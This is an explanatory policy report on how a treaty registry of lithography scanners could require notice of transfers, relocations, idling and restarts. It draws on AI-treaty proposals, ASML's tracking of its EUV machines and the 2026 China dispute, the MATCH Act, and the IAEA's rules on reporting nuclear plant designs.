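# Notification rules for moving, selling, idling and restarting registered lithography scanners

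## Lithography scanners, registries and the four events to be reported

A lithography scanner is a machine that prints the pattern of an electronic circuit onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc from which manufacturers cut computer chips. The chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence need extremely fine patterns, and very few companies can build a scanner that prints them. For that reason, some researchers who design international agreements on AI want governments to keep track of chipmaking machines as well as chips. Governments could do this with a registry, a list kept under a treaty that gives each scanner an identifier and records who holds it, where it is and whether it is running. No international list of scanners exists, and no treaty limits the making of AI chips. A registry would go out of date the first time somebody sold or moved a scanner, so it would need rules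 on what to report, to whom and how soon.

### What a scanner does

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In a chip factory, or fab, a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch that pattern into the material beneath or fill it with metal, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip (a processor, as opposed to a memory chip) needs more than 80 lithography steps.

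That last figure comes from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), in which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue for tighter American export controls. The report also describes the two families of scanner. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners pass light through lenses. The most capable, called immersion scanners, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long, and so print much finer features in one exposure. Almost every material absorbs this light, so EUV scanners steer it with mirrors. They make the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners, which cost $150 million to $400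 million each, and accounts for about 90 percent of immersion shipments.

A fab without EUV scanners can still print fine patterns with DUV scanners by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, which is called multi-patterning. SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as one chip in five is usable. DUV is a worse way to make AI chips, but it is feasible, so a treaty that registered only EUV scanners would leave this route open.

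### Why a treaty might register scanners

Registering scanners is attractive because they are few, large and hard to copy, whereas chips are small and numerous. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified the facilities that house 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites. By comparison, ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners in 2024, of which 129 were immersion machines.

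Analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that a treaty's scanner registry would guard against a later danger. They judge that nobody today could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. If developers learn to build dangerous AI systems with less computing power, a smaller and cruder fab would be enough, and tracking chipmaking equipment would then strengthen the controls. Even so, they expect hidden data centres to become a hard problem before hidden fabs do.

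However, most DUV scanners print ordinary chips for cars, appliances and phones, so a registry wide enough to close the multi-patterning route would bind many companies that have never made an AI chip. It would also need the cooperation of the firms that ship the remaining tenth of immersion scanners. With a complete registry, inspectors would still have to find out what each fab was printing.

### Chipmaking tools in published AI-treaty proposals

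*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and a technical body. Within 120 days, each party would give the technical body a register of its larger chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. A party planning to transfer AI chips, at home or abroad, would have to give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

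The draft treaty's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes lithography tools. Any sale or transfer of that equipment between parties needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose members weigh the risk that the receiving country will divert the machine or leave the treaty. Chip sales between parties, by contrast, have a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by lifespan, since AI chips typically last a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry under the treaty and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many more. They also name EUV machines among the key inputs that monitors might start with, and they have the technical body oversee the closure or conversion of monitored plants. However, the article on chip production sets no notice period for a tool and leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

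The draft never defines "transfer". In the article on chips the word plainly covers physical movement, with routes and receipts, but in the article on production it appears beside "sale", so it is unclear whether a company that moves a scanner between two of its own plants has transferred it. The draft also leaves parties free to trade equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. An immersion scanner in a 28-nanometre fab would seem to be exempt unless the annex listed its model. This exemption would miss changes of use like the one Fedasiuk and Torres describe, in which SMIC tested a scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones.

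*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that tracking specialised equipment such as EUV machines could identify all the relevant fabs. It does not develop the idea further and refers readers to other literature on the supply chain. A follow-up from the same initiative, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), instead addresses how to show that nobody has tampered with a chip between its design and its manufacture.

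Chip registries are standard in AI-treaty proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy published in 2026, rates them highly for a treaty because they resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven, inspections of fabs in three and export controls on fab equipment in two. Their table has no row for tracking the equipment itself, though its broad categories leave out some details, such as the Oxford remark about EUV machines. The closest proposal to a scanner registry is the "global compute supply registry" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), though it too is for chips. Chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. The registry would supply information for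 audits and sanctions but would not itself restrict trade. No AI-treaty proposal published by mid-2026 appears to specify how long before a scanner moves, or how soon after it stops, anyone must report it.

### Transfer, relocation, idling and reactivation

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a two-stage method for tracking chips. The first stage establishes where each chip is at a starting date, by declaration and inspection or as it leaves the factory, and the second makes sure it stays monitored. For scanners, the first stage is an inventory and the second is a duty to report when a scanner is moved, sold, idled or restarted.

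- *Transfer* is a change of a scanner's owner, operator or country. A memory-chip maker in Japan that sells a used immersion scanner to a fab in Singapore transfers it.
- *Relocation* is a move to another place under the same operator in the same country. A Taiwanese company that ships a scanner from its plant in the north of the island to its plant in the south relocates it.
- *Idling* means taking a scanner out of production for longer than a set period while it could still be restarted. A South Korean fab that switches off six scanners in a slump and leaves them in the cleanroom idles them once that period has run out.
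- *Reactivation* is the return of an idled scanner to production, as when the same fab restarts two of the six a year later.

A company that moves a scanner from its own fab in Germany to its own fab in the United States has not sold it, but the move is still a transfer because the scanner has changed country. A different government is now responsible for the machine, and the two national authorities, the offices that collect companies' reports, have to agree that one has released it and the other has received it.

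A lease is also a transfer, because the operator changes even though the owner does not. Returning the machine when the lease ends is another transfer. The rule also covers some harmless transactions, such as a fab selling its scanner to a bank and immediately leasing it back. The scanner stays in place, but the sale should still be reported because the registry would otherwise list the wrong owner.

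Moving a scanner within one building is neither a transfer nor a relocation, but moving it to another building on the same site is a relocation. If the registry records which building a scanner is in, an inspector can still find it after a move within that building, and the operator can correct the bay number in its next routine declaration. If such a move keeps the scanner out of production for longer than the set period, the operator reports idling, as it would for any other long stop.

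The set period keeps ordinary maintenance out of the registry. DUV scanners need specialised servicing about every six months, and treating each service as idling would make the useful reports hard to find. An idled scanner stays on the list however long it stands unused. Scher and colleagues have a sensible rule for chips, under which a party treats broken and surplus ones as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The same rule would suit a scanner in crates or in pieces, since parts can travel separately and a buyer can reassemble them.

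The four events do not cover upgrades. A fab can improve a scanner's performance without changing its owner, address or operating status, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese firms have done this with machines ASML shipped legally. A registry would have to include upgrades in its routine declarations or add a fifth event.

### Licences, notifications, reports and declarations

Discussions of tracking often run together four instruments that do different work.

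| Instrument | What the holder does | When | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Asks for permission | Before the event | Yes |
| Advance notification | States what will happen, and when | Before the event, by a minimum lead time | No |
| Post-event report | States what has happened | Within a set time after the event | No |
| Periodic declaration | Lists every scanner and its status | On fixed dates, whether or not anything has changed | No |

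Scanners already need export licences. Since 7 September 2024, ASML has had to apply to the Dutch government for permission to export two of its immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i (ASML, 2024). Newer immersion models already needed a Dutch licence, and EUV systems need one too. A licence permits a shipment but does not show whether or when the machine left, and the exporter may never use it. Nor does it normally govern what happens to the machine inside the importing country, unless it includes a condition on where the machine must stay.

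The 14-day rule for chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues is in effect a licence, though it resembles an advance notification, because the transfer cannot proceed until the technical body approves it. A factory manager who only has to give notice can book the truck as soon as the notice is in, while one who needs approval has to wait and may be refused. The draft also lets parties report emergency transfers "as soon as practicable", which in some cases will mean after the transfer.

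Nuclear inspection relies on periodic declarations. States declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors visit to check, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. Periodic declarations catch errors that reports of single events miss, but they go out of date. Under a 90-day cycle, a scanner that leaves its fab the day after a declaration is listed at its old address for almost three months.

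### Timely detection

How much such a delay matters depends on what somebody could do with the machine in the meantime. Nuclear inspectors apply a similar test. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, called safeguards, to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons (IAEA 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, makes "timely detection" of diversion the objective. Detecting diversion after a state has built a bomb is of little use, so inspectors ask how long the state would need to turn a given material into a weapon, and they check the more dangerous materials more often.

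A report to the registry is early enough if it arrives before anyone could put the scanner to a forbidden use, such as printing banned AI chips or printing any chips where inspectors cannot see. A scanner that has just moved cannot print saleable chips until engineers have installed and tested it, which gives the inspectorate, the treaty's international checking body, some time. An idled scanner still in its cleanroom faces fewer obstacles to printing again. A scanner bound for a country outside the treaty is a harder case because inspectors may have no right to follow it there, so the report must arrive in time to stop the shipment, however long the scanner would take to print its first wafer.

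Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling of a common immersion scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, including repeats for the critical layers. Running at that ceiling, one undetected scanner in an otherwise complete fab could process nearly 6,000 wafers in 90 days. Real output would be well below that, but a quarterly list would still be too slow as the only safeguard.

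The parties will want different reporting delays. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspecting side generally prefers short delays, which limit how long cheating could go unnoticed, while the inspected side may prefer longer ones, which help it protect sensitive information. For example, a dated notice that a company is about to ship its most valuable machines to a new plant would interest its competitors.

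The duty to report is useful even though someone who means to cheat will not send the notice. Companies move and sell scanners for ordinary reasons, so without a reporting rule, an inspector who finds one missing from a cleanroom learns very little. The rule makes the missing report itself a breach, which the inspector can act on without first proving that anyone has printed a forbidden chip.

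## How ASML tracks its EUV scanners, and the 2026 dispute over one in China

ASML's record of the EUV machines it has built is the closest thing to a scanner registry today. ASML keeps it mainly to service the machines, and no treaty gives anyone else a right to check it. In 2026 the US government questioned whether the record was complete, and ASML had to defend its claim that none of its EUV machines was in China.

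### The dispute

The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed it to do so. American officials had suggested before 2026 that one had reached China, but they produced no evidence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

In a series of private meetings, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told ASML's senior leaders he was concerned an EUV machine might have reached China. After meeting Lutnick in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". ASML's figures were 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide, 26 decommissioned and none in China. Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* made the meetings public in June.

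Several senior administration officials made a different allegation, telling Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had shipped to China specialised equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with other components that could go into one. They declined to show the evidence, calling it too sensitive. They also would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine in China, or why the government had not taken tougher action if they had such evidence.

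ASML denied all of this. It told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Read literally, the denial and the allegation could both be true, because a lifting frame is used on a scanner rather than in it, and a general-purpose part may fit an EUV machine without being designed for one.

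The Dutch government defended its controls and opened no investigation. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that all equipment, components and technology on its control lists need a licence and that it enforces this very strictly. A later version of the story, Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, reported Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, as saying that any investigation would fall to the customs service and that the government had started no action. He travelled to Washington in late June to defend Dutch enforcement. On 2 July he said in an interview for The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* that the Netherlands was still not investigating. Dutch customs could have only partial information in any case, because chipmakers in other countries hold most of the EUV fleet, and a machine that went to China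 from one of their fabs might never cross a Dutch border.

People briefed by American officials described the claim to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole EUV machine had reached China. Some thought components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and others suspected that the real grievance was ASML's trade in DUV machines. Components would matter because China is trying to build its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype and was testing it in a Shenzhen laboratory, but that the machine had not yet made a working chip.

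As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence for the allegation. ASML has not proved its case to outsiders either, since the public has seen only its totals. Bloomberg remarked that it was unclear what information could settle the matter. A registry could partly settle it, because inspectors could visit every machine listed and establish whether one of ASML's EUV scanners had gone missing. But because the registry lists only complete ASML machines, those visits would not reveal whether China had obtained modules or transport gear, or had built its own scanner.

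### What ASML can see of a working machine

ASML's confidence rests on a data link to its machines and on its customers' dependence on its engineers.

ASML has used a system called secureWISE for this link since 2005, and it supports all ASML tools, which would include DUV scanners, according to *A World Wide Secure Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a set of slides by an ASML employee. The system runs on the companies' own hardware, not in a public cloud, and it encrypts the data and uses firewalls and access controls to limit who can reach it. A summary of the talk, Gerhardt's *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, lists the system's uses as round-the-clock performance monitoring, predictive maintenance and improving yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer.

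ASML monitors its machines for commercial reasons. A stopped machine can cost a fab thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, so the company tries to predict faults before they happen. In the document it circulated in Washington, ASML presented the same monitoring as a safeguard, telling officials that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines.

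The engineers matter because EUV scanners need constant upkeep from ASML staff. ASML also told officials that customers cannot remove, transport or relocate an EUV system without its involvement, because the systems require specialised handling. This is a practical obstacle, so it depends on ASML controlling the equipment and the skills. The allegation about transport gear would therefore be serious even if no machine had moved, because an operator who had the gear and could hire people trained to use it would need ASML less.

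The table below lists what ASML would probably learn about each event a registry has to record, assuming the company's claims about EUV scanners are true.

| Event | From the data link | From its engineers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, with the machine left in place | Nothing | Nothing, unless the buyer or seller tells ASML |
| Move to another site or country | Loss of connection at the old site | Advance knowledge, because ASML takes part in the move |
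| Shutdown in place | An interruption or loss of connection, without the reason | Fewer requests for service |
| Restart in place | A returning signal, if the operator reconnects the machine | A request for help, if the machine needs work after the stop |

ASML's tracking works best for moves, since its staff would know the date beforehand and could confirm that the machine had arrived. It is weakest for sales. After a sale and leaseback, the scanner keeps sending the same data from the same place. A new operator would probably contact ASML to arrange servicing, but could choose when to do so. A registry would therefore have to rely on the buyer and the seller to report sales.

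A lost connection could mean that the fab has idled the scanner, that its network has failed or that somebody has cut the link on purpose. Fabs have ordinary reasons to restrict what a supplier can see. Microsoft's *Redefining customer support with mixed reality technology* reports that they are so protective of their designs and processes that they do not let ASML's engineers bring a phone or a computer into the cleanroom. Somebody would have to telephone or visit the fab to find out why a scanner had disconnected. ASML does not appear to have published how often healthy machines lose their connection or how quickly it follows up, so outsiders cannot judge whether its alerts would be quicker than a report from the operator.

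An operator who restarted a scanner without reconnecting it would avoid the alert but would still need maintenance. The ASML manager whom Microsoft interviewed said that when travel restrictions kept engineers out of customers' cleanrooms, there would have been "days if not weeks" of delay and downtime without remote support. This suggests that a hidden EUV scanner would run badly, but it does not establish how many wafers the scanner could print before it failed.

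The alerts go to ASML, which has its own interests in the matter. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the company expected China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. The anonymous American officials accused ASML of putting short-term profit ahead of national security, and ASML replied that it had always complied with export rules. Whoever is right, an inspectorate would have reason to want more than one company's word about its own customers. ASML's record would be most useful as a second source. Operators would report each event, ASML would supply its own list, and inspectors would look into any differences.

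### Decommissioned and disconnected machines

The 26 decommissioned machines are about one in 13 of the EUV scanners ASML has made. A decommissioned scanner presumably sends no data and needs no upkeep, so neither of ASML's tracking methods works on it. ASML told American officials that it also knows exactly where these machines are, but it must get that information from its own records, the owners or visits.

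The need for careful handling also protects a decommissioned scanner less well. Somebody who wants to run the machine again has to move it without damage, but somebody who wants to study a mirror or a light source can be rougher and take only that part. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* argues that the machine, with its 100,000 components, is too complex to build from spare or scrap parts or to reverse-engineer. Even if that is right, a single module could help a team that already has a prototype. Decommissioned scanners should therefore stay on the registry, like the broken chips in the draft treaty.

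ASML's totals also leave no category for a scanner that is idle, in transit or in storage. The 314 machines in operation and the 26 decommissioned ones add up to 340, which The Economist gives as the number ASML has produced. A scanner that a fab has switched off for a year and may restart presumably counts as "in operation". Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC once bought an EUV machine, which is still in the Netherlands. If that machine exists as a complete scanner, neither label describes it well. A registry would need a status for scanners that a customer has bought but never received.

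ASML told the Dutch government that it could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg story that Evertiq's *ASML* summarises. A remote command cannot reach a machine that is off the network, so a treaty could ask for a relocation lock, a device that would keep a scanner switched off after a move or a long loss of connection until the manufacturer released it. Fabs already need ASML's help in practice to restart a scanner, and the lock would make that help a technical requirement. ASML does not appear to have claimed that its scanners have such a lock. Fabs would worry about false alarms that stopped production, and some governments would dislike giving a foreign company the power to hold up their chip industry.

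### DUV scanners: resale, refurbishment and storage

ASML made its claims about alerts and moves for EUV machines only. DUV scanners are far more numerous, and many have had more than one owner. According to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, more than 5,000 of the company's lithography systems were in use in fabs at the end of 2022, and about 95 percent of those sold in the previous 30 years were still active. Together, these figures imply that roughly 260 machines were no longer in use. Some will be scrap and others may be in storage or waiting for a buyer, but ASML gives no breakdown.

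ASML also deals in used machines. It buys older systems back from customers, reconditions them in the Netherlands, Taiwan or the United States, and resells them. It refurbishes about 30 in a typical year, of which 20 to 25 belong to its older PAS family. The rest would come mainly from the TWINSCAN family, which includes the immersion scanners that matter most for AI chips. Each resale involves two transfers, one when ASML buys the machine and another when it sells it, and the machine often crosses at least one border. ASML would know about these sales because it is a party to them, but it would have less reason to hear of a sale between two fabs, especially if neither relied on it for servicing.

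By late 2023 ASML had not refurbished any EUV scanners, but it had designed them with refurbishment in mind. The second-hand trade will therefore probably expand to include them as the fleet ages, adding sales and moves to a record that has so far been fairly simple to keep.

Even the number of DUV scanners in China is unclear. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article from December 2026, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. (The world total of EUV machines happens to be the same.) Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* reported an earlier figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China from the company's country manager, but he was counting metrology tools, which measure wafers, as well as lithography machines. The lower figure probably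 covers only the more advanced scanners. A treaty's opening inventory would have to settle such differences before any notification rule could work, because a report that a scanner has moved is of little use if the scanner was never on the list.

Stockpiles are even harder to estimate. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. Bloomberg reports that ASML also sped up deliveries of some DUV models before Dutch controls on them took effect, which was legal but angered the Biden administration. A company that expects a ban has good reason to buy more scanners than it can install right away, so some may well be in crates. Neither published count separates scanners in use from those in storage, so the size of any Chinese stockpile is a guess.

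A crated scanner is close to the hardest kind for a manufacturer to track. It has never been on the network, so the manufacturer has no disconnection to notice, and its owner needs no servicing until installation. The seller knows where it was delivered, but the owner could later move it to another warehouse without the manufacturer's help. The registry would need an initial declaration of every crated scanner, warehouse inspections, and a report before anyone unpacks one.

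### Moving and requalification times

The test of timely detection depends on how long a move takes, but nobody in the dispute said how many days it takes to dismantle, ship, reinstall and requalify a scanner. ASML and its defenders argued from the size of the machine. An EUV scanner is as big as a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and travels in several aircraft, and Tom's Hardware concluded that nobody could divert such a shipment without an international scandal. Powers names the places where ASML refurbishes DUV machines but does not say how long the work takes.

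ASML and the large chipmakers must already have these figures, since they plan installations around them. Negotiators would have to obtain them for each model and each stage, because the stages matter for different reasons. Inspectors have their last chance to see the machine at its old address while it is being dismantled and packed. It could be diverted during shipping. Installation and requalification give inspectors time to reach the new address.

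The times that companies quote to customers would probably be too long to use as the lead time. A normal installation includes time to finish the cleanroom, wait for a convenient delivery slot and pass the customer's demanding acceptance tests. A government in a hurry could prepare the room beforehand, have engineers work through the night and accept a lower yield. The lead time should therefore be based on the fastest credible move, and engineers from ASML and the fabs would be best placed to estimate how long that would take.

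The cost of stopping a scanner makes early notice easier to give. At €2,000 a minute, a day of downtime costs the owner nearly €2.9 million, so companies have good reason to plan a move well ahead and should usually know the date long before packing begins.

### The MATCH Act and the servicing of machines in China

Much of what ASML can see of DUV scanners in China depends on servicing them, and a bill in the US Congress could end that servicing. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to align allies' export controls with American ones. The United States already bars its companies and citizens from maintaining certain restricted equipment in China, but the Netherlands and Japan have resisted imposing the same ban on their own engineers.

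Under the Senate version that Zhang describes, the United States would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to reach agreement with its allies. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on certain foreign equipment. Repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities would need American licences, and the department's policy would be to refuse them. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous opinion piece by Amuse on X, gives the House limit as 240 days, which would explain why some reports speak of eight months. To reach a Dutch company, Washington would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with technology of US origin.

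Supporters of the US bill want to stop China making advanced AI chips, and restricting servicing is a plausible way to apply pressure because DUV scanners wear out without it. The Dutch government objects to American law governing a Dutch company. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The lower house of the Dutch parliament also wants to stop the bill, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*. Beijing objected in July, when US lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would push China to develop competing technology faster.

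Much less of the debate has been about how a ban would affect what is known about the scanners. If ASML could not send engineers or software updates, it would lose the visits through which it learns where a scanner is and what condition it is in. A fab would also have little reason to keep a data link open to a supplier that could no longer help it. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran whom The Economist quoted in December, thinks the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. Chinese companies would then hold most of the knowledge about China's DUV fleet.

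By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act, though it looked likely to. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing. The bill would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than ban them from doing so.

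What ASML could still learn about its machines would then depend on how often Washington approved permits to service them. Permits could even improve the record if the Commerce Department required ASML to report the serial number, address and operating status of each machine it serviced. The same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, so its sponsors would be familiar with the idea. China would probably resist. It has recently given itself powers to penalise foreign companies that comply with American export controls, so ASML could break one country's rules by following the other's.

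A treaty that China had joined could avoid that conflict by requiring reports to the inspectorate instead of Washington. It should also place the duty on whoever services the scanner. If it named only the original manufacturer, the inspectorate would lose its second source of information whenever a fab switched to a local service company.

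## Nuclear design information and when a new or altered plant must be reported

ASML hears about an EUV scanner's move beforehand because its engineers take part in it. IAEA staff don't take part in building nuclear plants, so the agency relies on governments to report their plans and sets rules on how early they must do so. Until the early 1990s, a government could report as late as about six months before the plant first received nuclear material. The IAEA now expects a report as soon as somebody decides to build.

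### What design information is for

Design information is a government's description of a plant that will hold nuclear material. It covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the main equipment, how material moves through the building, and how the operator measures and accounts for it. Governments send this information on a standard form, the design information questionnaire.

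The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives practical reasons for wanting design information early. Inspectors need time to plan how they will monitor the plant, install and test their equipment, and budget for the work. If they talk to the designers soon enough, the builders can include features that make monitoring easier, which may save money over the plant's life. Inspectors also visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings, while they can still see pipes and passages that concrete will later hide. Their right to check the design lasts from before construction until the plant is decommissioned.

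### From 180 days to the decision to build

The standard safeguards agreement calls for design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new plant. It leaves the specific time limits to the subsidiary arrangements, a technical document that each government agrees with the IAEA. Code 3.1 of that document covers design information, and its original version normally required a report at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive its first nuclear material.

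Six months' notice gives inspectors reasonable time to prepare when a government wants its plant inspected, but it is a poor safeguard against a government that wants to hide one, because the plant may take years to build and the government could keep it secret for nearly all of that time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice. A government could finish an enrichment plant and leave the treaty before its report was due. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use.

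After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement, had been secretly developing several ways of enriching uranium. Some of this work used nuclear material that Iraq should have declared under any version of the rules. However, Iraq was also building an enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat that had not yet received any nuclear material, and the original code did not require it to report an unfinished plant.

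The IAEA Board of Governors discussed design information in December 1991 and acted on a revised paper in February 1992. A year later, the IAEA said the aim was to improve the chances of detecting nuclear activities that governments should have declared but had not. It said early notice of any decision to build or modify a plant would help with this and build confidence.

The modified code, as the IAEA's guidance sets it out, has several stages.

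| Stage | What the government sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Preliminary design information | As soon as the government decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first |
| Design and construction | Further information as the design develops | Early in project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning |
| Before construction | A completed questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
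| Before start-up | A completed questionnaire based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| Decision to make a significant change | Information on the proposed change | As soon as the operator or government decides on it |
| After a significant change | Information on the plant as altered | As soon as possible after the work ends |
| After any other change | Updated information | With the next routine report of changes in the plant's nuclear material |

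The old deadline still applies, as the fourth stage. The new first stage requires very little information. The IAEA's example of an adequate early notice is "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each". A government can send that on the day of the decision, before it has any drawings. The detailed and expensive paperwork follows once the details exist.

Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most safeguards procedures, but even these countries must report plans for a new plant as early as possible. The equivalent for scanners would be a country that has none and whose first chipmaker orders one. The code also counts a plant as existing if it is under construction when the safeguards agreement takes effect, so the government must report it within 60 days. A scanner treaty could apply the same rule to machines that are on order or still in crates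 when it takes effect.

If somebody had photographed the Ash Sharqat site, Iraq could have told the IAEA under the original code that its report was not yet due. The modified code would not have made Saddam Hussein's government honest, but it would have required Iraq to explain why it had not reported the site.

### Altered plants

Adding a doorway to a storage hall may make the inspectors' cameras useless, so the IAEA wants to hear about alterations before the work begins. The modified code calls for a report as soon as someone decides to make a significant change. Each plant's Facility Attachment lists the changes that count as significant. Under the guidance, national authorities should require operators to tell them about a change while still considering it, so that the authorities can report the decision once it is made.

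Two recent drafts show how legislators turn this into duties for companies. The UK Government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which ministers laid before Parliament for approval, would create a category of "repurposed facility". A plant falls into it when a design change alters its purpose or type, the category of nuclear material it holds, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. The operator would report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national authority, three times:

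- preliminary information as soon as it has decided on the change;
- full information, based on the final design, at least 200 days before the conversion starts;
- information on the converted plant as built, at least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives.

If a company decided in January 2027 to convert a fuel plant and sent the final design on 1 March, it could not start work before 17 September. If it then sent the as-built information on 1 June 2028, the first material could not arrive before 18 December. For any other change in design information, the operator would have 15 days to report, half the current period.

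The UK's 200 days are 20 more than the IAEA's 180, presumably to give the regulator time to check a company's report and forward it before the government's own deadline. Scanner reports would also pass through a national authority, so a single deadline for companies and governments would leave the authority no time to check and forward them.

The European Union, which runs its own nuclear safeguards through a body called Euratom, chose different periods. The draft regulation attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) requires operators to report a change of purpose, type or layout as soon as they decide on it, and no later than 20 days before work is due to start. That minimum is a tenth of the notice the British draft requires for a similar conversion. For new plants, operators would send a preliminary declaration once they have defined the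 main design options, and the first details would have to arrive no later than the first application for a construction licence. Commission inspectors would have six months to send their first comments or ask for more information.

Both drafts use the decision as the trigger, with a date that an outsider can check as a backup. An inspector may never learn when a company's directors decided, but can find out when the company applied for a licence or when the builders arrived.

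### Iran and the modified code

Iran has argued with the IAEA about Code 3.1 for almost two decades. It accepted the modified code in 2003, after an opposition group exposed a large enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and going back to the original. It said its parliament had never ratified the change.

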